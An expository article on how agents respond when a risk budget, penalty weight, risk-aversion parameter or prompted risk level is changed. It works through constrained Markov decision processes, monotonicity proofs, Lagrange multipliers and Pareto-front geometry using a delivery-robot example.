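# How agents respond when their allowed risk is raised or lowered

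## What a risk setting is and what it would mean to follow it

A risk setting is any input that tells an agent how much risk it may take. An agent here is a system that chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as software that drives a car, a program that recommends medical treatment or a language model that carries out tasks. The setting can be a cap on expected harm, a penalty for harm, a degree of risk aversion or a sentence in an instruction. Designers include one because the right amount of caution varies. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that works under one limit on an empty highway and another in a crowded city, without being retrained.

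In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019) trained an agent of this kind to drive a simulated car on a two-lane road. Slow vehicles block the way ahead and others approach in the opposite lane. The agent can speed up, slow down, change lane or do nothing, and it scores points for speed. Its risk setting is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the average share of the drive it may spend in the oncoming lane. At 0, the car keeps to its lane and drives slowly. At 0.2, it sometimes pulls out to pass the vehicle in front, then promptly steers back. At 1, it moves into the oncoming lane at once and drives as fast as it can, dodging oncoming vehicles.

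Suppose the owner turns the setting from 0 to 0.2. The journey will probably be faster, but the owner might also expect the car to spend at most a fifth of its time on the wrong side, to behave almost the same at 0.21, and to still make at 0.3 every overtaking manoeuvre it makes at 0.2. These expectations are separate, and the simulated car already fails to stay within its limit. With the setting at 0, it still averaged about a tenth of its time in the oncoming lane, probably because its neural network underestimated the cost of its own future behaviour.

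### The constrained problem

The usual model of such an agent is a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of decisions made in sequence when outcomes are partly random. It consists of states (the position and speed of every vehicle), actions (faster, slower, change lane) and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may choose at random, with a fixed probability for each action. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

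A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second number, cost, which scores harm or danger and stays separate from reward. In the driving task every time step in the oncoming lane costs 1/H, where H is the number of steps in a drive, so a drive spent wholly on the wrong side costs 1. The problem is then to find

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le b .$$

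Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, γ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less, and b is the risk budget. The expectation averages over everything random, including the other drivers' behaviour and the policy's own random choices. The agent's realised risk is the expected cost its behaviour produces at a given setting, which may differ from the budget.

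Two policies can earn the same reward within the same budget but have different costs. Carrara and colleagues break the tie by choosing the policy with the lower cost. Without this rule, "the best policy at budget b" would have no definite realised risk, and an agent could switch back and forth between safer and more dangerous policies with equal reward, even as its owner moved the setting in one direction.

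### Average harm and the chance of harm

A budget on expected cost limits the average cost over many runs. It does not guarantee that any particular run stays under the limit, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

A limit on expected damage can allow much more damage in a single run than a strict limit does. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and going right, after which it receives no more of either. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. If only the *expected* damage may not exceed 5, going left with probability 5/6 at every step is equally good. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but under the random one about a third of runs exceed 5 units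 of damage and roughly one in six reach 10 or more.

An owner who cares about whether harm happens at all can limit its probability instead. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, whose training method accepts either sort of limit, write this version as

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \text{ is safe at every step } t\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta ,$$

where δ is the largest acceptable chance of leaving the safe states during a run. They note that the two limits are not equivalent. Take a hundred drives. If ten of them have one collision each, the expected number of collisions per drive is 0.1 and the chance of having any is 10%. If a single drive has ten collisions, the expected number is again 0.1 but the chance is 1%. A budget on the expected number treats these two records alike, while a 5% limit on the chance admits only the second. Which limit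 suits the owner depends on whether the tenth collision in a drive is as bad as the first.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a limit on expected cost as more lenient than a limit on probability, but that depends on the numbers. If every unsafe step costs 1, with no discounting, the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so a budget of 0.05 on expected cost also keeps the probability at or below 0.05, often well below. If harm can count only once per run, the two quantities are equal, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this to turn a limit on probability into a limit on expected cost. Carrara and colleagues give another example, a spoken booking system whose callers may lose patience and hang up. A caller can hang up only once per call, so at a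 cost of 1 per hang-up, a budget of 0.5 allows at most half the callers to hang up.

Some agents have both a budget and a limit on the probability of exceeding it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives an agent a budget at the start of each run and requires, separately for each budget, that the probability of overspending stay at or below δ. Allowing such an agent more risk could mean raising the budget or raising δ, so the owner has to specify which.

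### Four kinds of setting

A *risk budget* limits expected cost or the probability of harm, in units that the owner can check, such as a share of driving time or collisions per trip. As the budget rises, an ideal agent moves along the Pareto front, the set of policies where reward can't increase without more cost and cost can't decrease without less reward. The agent can use the same budget in different ways. For example, a car with a budget of 0.2 may make many short overtakes or a few long ones.

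A *penalty weight* replaces the ceiling on cost with a deduction from reward. The agent maximises expected reward minus the weight times expected cost, so an owner who wants to permit more risk lowers the weight. The weight sets how much reward justifies each unit of cost, but not how much cost results. Carrara and colleagues object that a car maker who balances speed against crashes this way cannot control what combination of the two the best policy produces.

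In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the same complaint about deep learning in general and give an example in which no weight produces the wanted result. In the example, restated here in terms of reward and cost, an agent picks a number x between 0 and π/2, receives a reward of −cos x and incurs a cost of sin x. With a budget of 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, where the cost is exactly 0.5. If the cost is instead given a weight below 1, the agent chooses π/2, where the cost is 1. If the weight is above 1, it chooses 0, where the cost is 0. Choosing between these extremes with equal probability would give an average cost of 0.5, but the weight does not determine the probabilities, since at a weight of exactly 1 every mixture of the two scores the same.

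Even where a suitable weight exists, finding it takes work. In an experiment that Ramirez and colleagues replicate, at least half of a network's parameters had to be removed, and a search over weights needed seven training runs to get within a percentage point of that target. They add that lowering a weight relaxes a requirement as surely as raising a stated limit does, but is harder for an auditor to see because it can pass for routine tuning. They accept weights for soft preferences, and they concede that a limit satisfied on training data may not hold on new data.

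A *risk-aversion parameter* changes how heavily an agent weighs bad outcomes against good ones on a single scale, so it needs no separate cost signal. A coin toss that pays $0 or $10 is worth $5 to a risk-neutral agent, less to a risk-averse one, and more to a risk-seeking one. *R2L* (2025) lists a common form in which positive values make the agent risk-averse, negative values make it risk-seeking, and values near zero leave it close to risk-neutral. Other forms look mainly at the worst outcomes. The parameter sets how much the agent will give up to avoid uncertainty, but it doesn't limit harm. Even an extremely risk-averse agent may cause harm often if the harm barely lowers its score.

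The remaining kind is a *level stated to a language model*, in words ("be cautious") or as a number. It changes the text the model works from, and no formula links that text to a rate of harm. The evidence so far is that verbal instructions affect behavior, but unevenly. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) gave several models a financial risk questionnaire and found that aggressive prompts raised every model's appetite for risk and cautious prompts lowered it, though less so for models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. In an auction experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), however, instructions to seek risk raised the prices that models set, while instructions to avoid risk left prices close to those set with no instruction. *AlphaAgents* (2025) dropped the risk-seeking profile from its stock-picking system because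 its output was nearly indistinguishable from that of the risk-neutral profile.

An agent can also respond strongly to a risk setting without responding sensibly. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) had models bid in auctions where the best strategy is to bid one's true value, regardless of one's attitude to risk. A risk-averse persona still increased the average underbid from 2.67 to 4.71, and a risk-seeking one led Anthropic's model Claude to overbid by 8.40.

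### Five demands that "coherent" can mean

An owner who wants an agent to respond coherently to its risk setting may be asking for any of five things. In all five, raising the setting means permitting more risk, whether the underlying number goes up or down.

1. Realised risk stays within the stated limit. This makes sense only where the setting names a level, so a penalty weight can neither pass nor fail. Trained agents often fail. When Yao and colleagues simply fed the limit to a standard algorithm as an extra input, it overshot by 12.2 on average in a task with a simulated car and by 13.2 in one with a drone, for limits between 10 and 70. Their own method overshot by 1.6 and 0.3.

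2. Total reward and total realised risk are monotone, meaning that neither ever falls as the setting rises. Staying level is acceptable.

3. Small changes of the setting cause small changes of behaviour. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) moved a cost limit only between 2.8 and 3.3, and for one treatment agent the rate of safe lactate readings was near perfect at some limits and dropped at others.

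4. Permissions are nested: everything the agent does or may do at a stricter level, it also does or may do at every looser one. A rule in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has this property by construction. In each state the agent may take only those actions whose estimated cost lies at or below a threshold, and a higher threshold can add actions to the list but never strike one off.

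5. A choice that stays allowed when the budget shrinks is still made. Choice theorists know this as property α. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whatever a person chooses from a large set, they also choose from any smaller set that still contains it.

The encyclopedia gives two examples of respectable people violating Property α, even though it sounds like a minimal requirement of consistency. Erna, a polite dinner guest, takes an apple when the basket also holds an orange, but takes nothing when the apple is the last piece of fruit. A visitor who would happily stay for tea goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. In the second case, the visitor learns something about the host from the menu, and an agent can similarly learn something from its budget. An agent that interprets a cut from 0.3 to 0.1 as a hint that the road is dangerous may be right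 to give up a manoeuvre that 0.1 would still permit.

An agent can easily meet one of these demands and fail another. If a car always uses exactly twice its budget in the oncoming lane, its totals rise with the setting, but it breaks every limit above zero. Another car might pass tractors at a budget of 0.1 but, at 0.3, save its whole budget for passing one long convoy. Its totals may rise too, but what it does at the stricter setting is not nested in what it does at the looser one. Whether behaviour should move predictably in one direction as the setting rises therefore depends on which demand the owner has in mind. A short proof shows that an ideal agent with a budget satisfies the demand on totals, though it may take a particular action at one setting and not at a higher one.

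None of the five requires the setting to affect the agent's behaviour. A car that never leaves its lane, at any budget, satisfies them all. An owner who wants a setting that works has to check separately whether changing it changes what the agent does. It may not, as the discarded risk-seeking profile in *AlphaAgents* illustrates.

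## Predicting how reward and total risk change with a budget

An ideal agent knows the true reward and risk of every policy available to it, and chooses the one with the highest reward among those within its risk budget. For example, a delivery robot might have three policies. Driving slowly earns a reward of 4 per delivery with a 1% risk of an accident, driving at medium speed earns 8 with a 3% risk, and driving fast earns 10 with a 7% risk. The budget is the highest accident risk per delivery that the owner will accept. If the robot must use the same speed for every delivery, it drives slowly when the budget is at least 1% but below 3%, at medium speed when it is at least 3% but below 7%, and fast when it is 7% or more. Below 1%, none of the three policies is acceptable.

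With only three policies, it is easy to see that reward and risk rise together. A real agent chooses among an enormous number of policies that nobody has listed, but its owner can still predict whether total reward and total risk will rise or fall when the budget changes.

### Why neither total can fall

Let R(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected cost, and V(b) the highest expected reward available at budget b. If the budget rises from b to b′, every policy that fitted the old budget also fits the new one, so V(b′) is at least V(b).

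The argument about risk needs one more step, which relies on the tie rule from Carrara and colleagues that the agent picks the lower-risk of two policies with equal reward. Let π be the agent's choice at b and π′ its choice at b′. Suppose realised risk fell, so that C(π′) < C(π).

1. Since C(π) is at most b, C(π′) is below b. The agent could therefore have chosen π′ at the smaller budget.
2. π was the best choice at b, so R(π) ≥ R(π′). π′ is the best choice at b′, where π is also available, so R(π′) ≥ R(π). The two rewards are equal.
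3. At b, then, the agent had two policies with equal reward and took the more costly one, which breaks the tie rule. Realised risk cannot have fallen.

The same steps give the sharper prediction that when the budget rises from b to b′, either both totals stay the same or the new realised risk is above the old budget. If an owner raises the robot's budget from 2% to 4% and its risk rises from 1% to 1.5%, the robot is not ideal, because the 2% budget already allowed the 1.5% policy.

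Without the tie rule, the result can fail, but only in a harmless way. Suppose the robot can also drive at medium speed with its lights off, for the same reward of 8 but a risk of 5%. A robot that doesn't follow the tie rule might leave its lights off at a budget of 5% and turn them on at 6%, which would lower its risk from 5% to 3%.

The proof does not require convexity, which here would mean that the agent can also average any two of its policies. The result holds whether the agent can choose from three policies or from every policy a neural network can represent. The cost can be expected damage, the chance of an accident or some other number, as long as the same number defines the limit and measures the result. But the proof covers only totals, not the individual actions that make them up.

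### The same idea in choice theory

The proof depends on the claim that if a policy chosen at the larger budget b′ also fits the smaller budget b, it must be chosen at b too. This is property α, which choice theorists also call contraction consistency because it concerns what happens when the set of options shrinks. Here the set shrinks from the policies within b′ to those within b.

An agent satisfies property α whenever it picks the best option according to one fixed ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exact condition is that the ranking compares every pair of options and has no cycles. The ideal agent ranks options by higher reward, then breaks ties by lower total risk. But any other fixed ranking without ties would also keep total risk from falling as the budget rises. For example, if a robot always picks the quietest policy within its budget, its total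 risk never falls as the budget rises, though its reward may well fall. A test of total risk therefore checks whether the agent's priorities stay the same from one budget to the next, but not whether they are what its owner wanted.

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) cites a result by the economist Amartya Sen that choices follow a preference relation exactly when they satisfy property α and a second condition called expansion. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two combined. Budgets always meet this condition, because combining the policies within a smaller budget with those within a larger one just gives the larger set.

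A total risk that rises with the budget is only weak evidence that an agent chooses consistently, because some inconsistent agents show the same pattern. One of Sen's examples is a person who always takes the next-to-largest slice of cake. A robot built like that would drive at the next-to-fastest speed its budget permits, so it would go slowly at 3% and at medium speed at 7%. Its total risk rises with the budget, but it violates property α because it chooses medium speed at 7% after passing it up at 3%, where it was also available. A total that falls as the budget rises is strong evidence that something is wrong.

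### What an extra unit of risk buys

So far the robot has used one speed for every delivery, and at a budget of 2% it leaves half of its budget unused. It can do better by tossing a coin before each delivery and driving slowly on heads and at medium speed on tails. Its average risk is then 2% and its average reward 6. For a budget b between the risks c₁ and c₂ of two neighbouring policies, Carrara and colleagues have their agent use the riskier policy with probability

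$$p=\frac{b-c_1}{c_2-c_1}.$$

At a budget of 5%, this gives an even mix of medium and fast.

| Budget | One speed only | With mixing | Extra reward per extra percentage point of risk, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | slow: reward 4, risk 1% | half slow, half medium: reward 6, risk 2% | 2 |
| 5% | medium: reward 8, risk 3% | half medium, half fast: reward 9, risk 5% | 0.5 |
| 8% | fast: reward 10, risk 7% | fast: reward 10, risk 7% | 0 |

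Raising the budget brings diminishing returns, and this is always true if the agent can choose between policies at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin to choose between the best policies for any two budgets. Its expected total risk is at most the average of the two budgets, and its expected reward is the average of the two rewards, so the best reward at the halfway budget is at least that high. The same argument works for a biased coin. V is therefore concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

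An owner can use this to check whether a robot has found the best policy for its budget. Suppose that a delivery robot earns 4 at a budget of 1%, 10 at 7%, but only 5 at 3%. If it drove slowly, as it does at 1%, on two thirds of deliveries and fast, as it does at 7%, on the rest, its average risk would also be 3% and it would earn 6. The robot has therefore missed a better policy at 3%.

The owner can also predict from concavity how much of the budget an ideal agent will use. A concave curve that never falls stays flat once it becomes flat. The robot therefore uses its whole budget up to 7% and ignores any increase beyond that.

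Mixing policies keeps the average risk within the budget, but some deliveries exceed it. With a budget of 2%, half of the deliveries carry a 3% risk, so an owner who wants every delivery to stay at or below 2% has to forbid the coin toss. The concavity argument also requires a risk measure that averages when policies mix, such as expected damage or the probability of an accident. The variance of delivery times does not average this way, because a mix of a reliably slow and a reliably fast policy varies more than either. If the limit were on variance, raising it would still never lower the totals, but returns would not necessarily diminish.

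An agent that makes many decisions in sequence needs little randomness to maximise its reward under a limit. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) studied agents that maximise long-run average reward while keeping long-run average cost within a limit. Their intended applications were computer and communication networks, where an operator might limit how often the system crashes. They proved that if some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit, the best policy either takes a fixed action in each state or tosses a biased coin at each step to choose between two such policies. A note added in proof reduces the randomness further, to a random choice between two actions in at most one state.

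Beutler and Ross warn that choosing between the two policies with a fair coin at every step need not produce a cost halfway between theirs, because each toss affects which states the agent reaches next. But the cost changes continuously with the coin's bias, so some bias makes the cost equal the budget.

Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) contains the standard results for discounted costs, and *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) restates them. The central idea is to describe a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are then weighted sums of these shares. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupation measures are exactly the averages of those of the non-random policies. Finding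 the best policy becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear limits. With a single budget, the solution again needs a random choice in at most one state. According to MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, the optimal value of any linear program is piecewise linear in each limit. A plot of the agent's best reward against its budget therefore consists of straight segments, like the robot's.

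### The Lagrange multiplier and the envelope result

The slope of V is the extra reward per extra unit of permitted risk. Economists call it a shadow price, and it equals the Lagrange multiplier, the number λ in the expression

$$L(\pi)=R(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(b-C(\pi)\big).$$

With the right λ, the best policy within the budget also maximises L. For the robot at a budget of 2%, the right λ is 2 when risk is measured in percentage points. Driving slowly then gives L = 4 + 2(2 − 1) = 6, driving at medium speed gives 8 + 2(2 − 3) = 6, and driving fast gives 10 + 2(2 − 7) = 0. Slow and medium tie, so shifting deliveries from one to the other leaves L unchanged. When the budget b rises slightly, L changes only because b appears in its formula, so it increases at a rate of λ.

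This is an instance of the envelope theorem, which lets one find how the best value responds to a small change in a parameter by holding the choice fixed and looking only at the parameter's direct effect. Textbook versions assume a smooth or convex set of choices. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) showed that the formula holds for any set of choices, wherever the value has a derivative.

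That last condition matters at the corners of the curve. At a budget of exactly 3%, the robot would lose 2 units of reward per percentage point if the budget fell but gain only 0.5 if it rose, and every λ between 0.5 and 2 is a valid multiplier. If the robot can't mix, the graph is a staircase whose slope is 0 except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The slopes then can't be used to predict the rise in reward from 4 to 10, because all of it happens at the jumps.

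Even where the slope exists, it is a poor guide to large changes. Stanford University's *Duality*, a set of lecture slides, gives a bound that holds over any distance. Restated for rewards, it is

$$V(b')\ \le\ V(b)+\lambda\,(b'-b).$$

The multiplier therefore tends to overstate how much reward an owner gains by loosening the budget and understate how much they lose by tightening it. At a budget of 5%, where λ is 0.5, the predicted loss from a cut to 2% is 1.5 units of reward, but the robot actually loses 3.

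An agent that leaves part of its budget unused has a multiplier of zero, because a larger budget would not help it. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states this rule, known as complementary slackness, for constrained decision processes in general: either the multiplier is zero or the agent uses the budget exactly.

In rare cases no finite multiplier exists. Beutler and Ross point out that this can happen when the budget equals the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. Suppose an agent picks a number x between 0 and 1, for a reward of √x and a risk of x. The slope of reward against budget grows without limit as the budget approaches zero. With a penalty weight λ above ½, the agent picks x = 1/(4λ²). At a weight of 10 its risk is 0.0025, and no finite weight brings it to zero. The problem doesn't arise when the agent has only finitely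 many policies to mix, as the robot does.

### The proof for a penalty weight

An agent with penalty weight λ maximises R(π) − λC(π). Its cost never rises as the weight rises, and the proof is even shorter. Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

$$R(\pi_1)-\lambda_1 C(\pi_1)\ \ge\ R(\pi_2)-\lambda_1 C(\pi_2),$$

$$R(\pi_2)-\lambda_2 C(\pi_2)\ \ge\ R(\pi_1)-\lambda_2 C(\pi_1).$$

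Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves

$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,\big(C(\pi_1)-C(\pi_2)\big)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, C(π₁) is at least C(π₂). This time the proof needs no tie rule, so the higher weight never produces the higher cost, however the agent breaks ties. By the first inequality, reward cannot rise with the weight either, as long as weights are not negative. Beutler and Ross prove both facts for long-run averages.

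The two inequalities also limit how much reward the agent gives up. If risk falls when the weight rises from λ₁ to λ₂, the reward lost per unit of risk avoided lies between λ₁ and λ₂. The robot drives fast at a weight of 0.2, at medium speed at 1 and slowly at 3. Going from fast to medium loses 2 units of reward and cuts risk by 4 percentage points, a rate of 0.5, which is between 0.2 and 1. Going from medium to slow loses 4 units and cuts risk by 2 points, a rate of 2, which is between 1 and 3. An owner can check these rates without knowing what other policies the agent had. The direction of change is as predictable with a weight as with a budget, though a weight can skip levels of risk that a budget would reach.

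### What it means when risk falls as the budget rises

Suppose an owner raises a robot's budget from 3% to 7% and its measured risk falls from 3% to 2%. The owner should first check that the comparison is fair. Both tests must begin from the same mix of starting situations, since the best policy under a limit generally depends on where the agent starts, as Zadorojniy and Shwartz note. Both tests must also include enough deliveries. A robot with a true risk of 3% averages three accidents per hundred deliveries, but two or four would not be unusual. Finally, the robot must not treat the budget as a clue about how dangerous the streets are, because its ranking of policies might then change with the budget. If the comparison is fair, the proof leaves three explanations.

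The robot may have failed to find the best policy, and comparing its rewards at the two budgets shows at which one. If it earns 8 at the 3% budget and 9 at the 7% budget, the search at 3% failed, because the policy it found at 7% has less risk and more reward and was also available at 3%. If it earns 8 at 3% but only 6 at 7%, the search at 7% failed, because the robot should have kept the policy it had at 3%. If the rewards are equal, the robot broke the tie rule at 3%.

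It may instead have misjudged the risk. An agent chooses using its own risk estimates, so the proof applies to those estimates. Suppose a wheel fault makes the robot unsteady only at medium speed, where the true risk is 9% but the robot still estimates 3%. Raising the budget from 3% to 7% moves it to fast driving, and its true risk falls from 9% to 7%. The owner can detect this by comparing the robot's risk estimates at the two budgets with the accident records. If the estimates rise while accidents fall, the estimates are wrong. Carrara and colleagues' simulated car, which strayed into the oncoming lane even at a budget of zero, probably also misjudged its risk.

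Or the owner may be measuring a different cost from the one the budget limits. Many agents limit a discounted cost, while their owners count accidents. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that always causes one scrape twenty steps into a run has a discounted cost of about 0.12, and a policy with a 30% chance of one scrape at the start has a discounted cost of 0.3. A budget of 0.2 allows only the first policy. If the second earns more, an ideal agent switches to it when the budget rises to 0.4, and the average number of scrapes per run falls from 1 to 0.3. The agent stays within its budget both times, which the owner could confirm by discounting the recorded scrapes in the same way.

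## Where behaviour changes smoothly and where it jumps

If the delivery robot can mix speeds, raising its risk budget from 2% to 2.1% changes little. It drives at medium speed on 55% of deliveries instead of 50%, and its average reward goes from 6 to 6.2. If it must use one speed for every delivery, it drives slowly until the budget reaches 3%, then switches to medium speed for all of them.

### Corners and edges of the Pareto front

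A plot of the robot's best reward against its risk has a corner for each speed and a straight edge between neighbouring corners, where the robot mixes two speeds. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that much larger problems have the same geometry, assuming finitely many states and actions, discounted totals and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. Plotting the total reward and total cost of every policy fills a convex polygon. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, which takes a fixed action in each state. The Pareto front is a connected part of the polygon's boundary, so it has no gaps.

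Li and colleagues also proved that the policies at two neighbouring corners almost surely differ in exactly one state, meaning that exceptions have probability zero if one draws the rewards and transition probabilities at random. An exception requires a coincidence, such as a robot that can take a risk at either of two crossings and gets exactly the same reward per unit of risk at both. The front then runs straight from taking neither risk to taking both, so the policies at its two ends differ at both crossings. If the reward per unit of risk differs even slightly between the crossings, the front bends and gains a corner where the robot takes only the better risk.

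The proof considers an agent that shifts gradually from one corner's policy to another's by randomising in every state where they differ. If the policies differ in one state, the agent's totals trace a straight line. If they differ in several, the totals trace a curve in almost every problem. Edges are straight, so the policies at their ends must differ in only one state. This makes the front much easier to search. With 8 states and 7 actions there are 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but only 48 differ from any given policy in one state. The algorithm of Li and colleagues finds one corner by solving an ordinary problem without a limit, then moves between corners whose policies differ in one state.

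Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, extend the result to long-run averages. They assume that, under any policy, the agent ends up circulating within a single group of states, wherever it started. The front is again continuous and made of flat pieces. To avoid the "almost surely" qualifier, they count corners in the space of occupancy measures, which here are long-run shares of time. The policies at neighbouring corners always differ in one state, although several such steps can still happen to line up along one edge of the reward-cost plot.

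An agent can reach any point on one of these edges by randomising in a single state, which fits Beutler and Ross's earlier result. Luo and Pappas also give the exact bias of the coin. Suppose the owner wants a share w of the agent's time to follow policy 1 and the rest to follow policy 2. If the policies spend shares ν₁ and ν₂ of their time in the state where they differ, the agent should choose policy 1's action there with probability

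$$\alpha=\frac{w\,\nu_1}{w\,\nu_1+(1-w)\,\nu_2}.$$

For example, suppose a robot leaves its depot on either a ten-minute loop or a five-minute loop. Counting in minutes, it spends a tenth of its time at the depot if it always takes the long loop and a fifth if it always takes the short one. To divide its time equally between the loops, the robot should take the long one on a third of its departures. If it chose by flipping a fair coin, it would spend two thirds of its time on the long loop.

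The main example is a sensor that sends measurements to a distant receiver and has to save energy. At every corner of the front, the sensor transmits once a certain time has passed since its last successful update. Allowing more transmissions shortens this waiting time one step at a time, so whenever the sensor would transmit at a strict setting, it would also transmit at a looser one.

### One changed action can change the whole route

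Few agents are as orderly as the sensor. Suppose a delivery robot's policy lists a turn for each of 40 junctions, and two neighbouring corner policies differ only at the first, where one turns left over a bridge and the other turns right through a market. After that turn, the two routes may not share a single street. As the budget rises along the edge between the two policies, the probability of turning right rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Total reward and risk rise smoothly with it, but each delivery still follows one route or the other.

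The same is true of speeds. At a budget of 3%, the robot that mixes always drives at medium speed. At 3.1%, it drives fast on one delivery in forty. Whether this is a small change in behaviour depends on whether the owner cares about how often the robot drives fast or about the fastest it ever drives.

### What Berge's theorem guarantees

In 1959 the mathematician Claude Berge proved the maximum theorem, which describes how the solution of a maximisation problem responds to a parameter. The theorem applies when the quantity to maximise varies continuously with both the choice and the parameter. The set of allowed choices must also be non-empty, compact (roughly, bounded and including its own edges) and change continuously with the parameter.

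Under these conditions the best achievable value changes continuously, but the theorem guarantees only upper hemicontinuity for the choices that achieve it. This means that if the best choices approach a limit as the parameter approaches some value, that limit is among the best choices at that value. Other choices may tie with it there, and the agent may switch to one of them as soon as the parameter moves past that value.

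A small change in the penalty weight changes the robot's best score only slightly, but it can change the robot's behaviour abruptly. With a weight of 0.49 per percentage point of risk, the best score is 6.57, from driving fast. With a weight of 0.51, the best score is 6.47, from driving at medium speed. The robot changes speed on every delivery, and its risk drops from 7% to 3%. The two speeds tie at a weight of exactly 0.5.

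*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) applies Berge's theorem to reinforcement learning, mainly to explain why small changes in reward can abruptly change how a language model behaves. If the reward for each step changes by at most ε, the value of any action under the best policy changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.9, that limit is 10ε. But where two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make either one the sole best action, so an agent that always picks a single action will jump from one to the other. Choosing evenly between tied actions doesn't prevent the jump, because the probability of one action still goes from one half to 1 when the tie breaks. Changing a penalty weight changes the reward for every penalised step, so it can cause the same jumps.

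Xu also proves that the jumps disappear if the agent earns a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. Suppose the bonus makes the robot choose each speed with probability proportional to e^(score/0.5). Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 then lowers the share of fast deliveries from 52% to 48%, whereas without the bonus it fell from 100% to zero. However, the bonus also makes the robot sometimes choose clearly worse options. At a weight of 1, the robot still drives fast on nearly 2% of deliveries, even though fast driving scores only 3 and medium speed scores 5.

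A budget behaves differently because it changes which choices the agent may make. If the robot can't mix speeds, medium speed becomes available only when the budget reaches 3%. The allowed set does not change continuously there, so Berge's theorem does not apply, and even the best reward jumps, from 4 to 8. If the robot can mix, the allowed set grows gradually and the best reward is continuous. There is also only one best mixture at each budget, so the mixture changes continuously too. Mixing therefore removes the jumps under a budget, but not under a penalty weight, because a single speed is still best on either side of a weight of 0.5.

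### A speed that no penalty weight selects

Suppose the robot gains a fourth policy, brisk driving, with a reward of 8.5 and a risk of 5%. Brisk driving lies below the line between medium and fast, since an even mix of those two has the same risk and earns 9. A robot that can mix policies will therefore never drive briskly, but one that must use a single speed will drive briskly whenever its risk budget is at least 5% and below 7%.

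| Budget | Best single speed | Penalty weights that select this speed | Reward if the robot can mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to just under 3% | slow: reward 4, risk 1% | above 2 | 4, rising towards 8 |
| 3% to just under 5% | medium: reward 8, risk 3% | between 0.5 and 2 | 8, rising towards 9 |
| 5% to just under 7% | brisk: reward 8.5, risk 5% | none | 9, rising towards 10 |
| 7% or more | fast: reward 10, risk 7% | below 0.5 | 10 |

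With a penalty weight λ, fast driving scores 10 − 7λ, brisk driving scores 8.5 − 5λ, and medium speed scores 8 − 3λ. Brisk driving scores at least as well as medium speed only if λ is at most 0.25, and at least as well as fast driving only if λ is at least 0.75, so no weight satisfies both conditions. As an owner raises the weight from zero, the robot's risk falls from 7% to 3% and then to 1%, skipping 5%.

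Ramirez and colleagues note that, in general, fixed weights can reach only the trade-offs on the convex envelope, which here is the chain of straight lines from slow to medium to fast. A limit on cost can reach every trade-off on the front. They add that owners cannot easily check in advance whether the weights miss the trade-off they want, because checking would require first solving the problem with the limit.

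Even if the agent can mix medium and fast, a penalty weight cannot select a particular mixture, because at a weight of 0.5 all mixtures score the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a task that weights cannot specify for this reason. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step meets both requirements exactly, but no fixed weighting of the three places ensures that the agent learns to do this.

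They solve this by continually changing the weights while the agent works. A region's weight rises when the agent has spent less than the required time there and falls when it has spent more. The agent never settles on one policy, but its long-run shares of time meet the requirements with probability 1. With this method, the robot would switch between medium and fast deliveries as its running average drifted below or above the budget.

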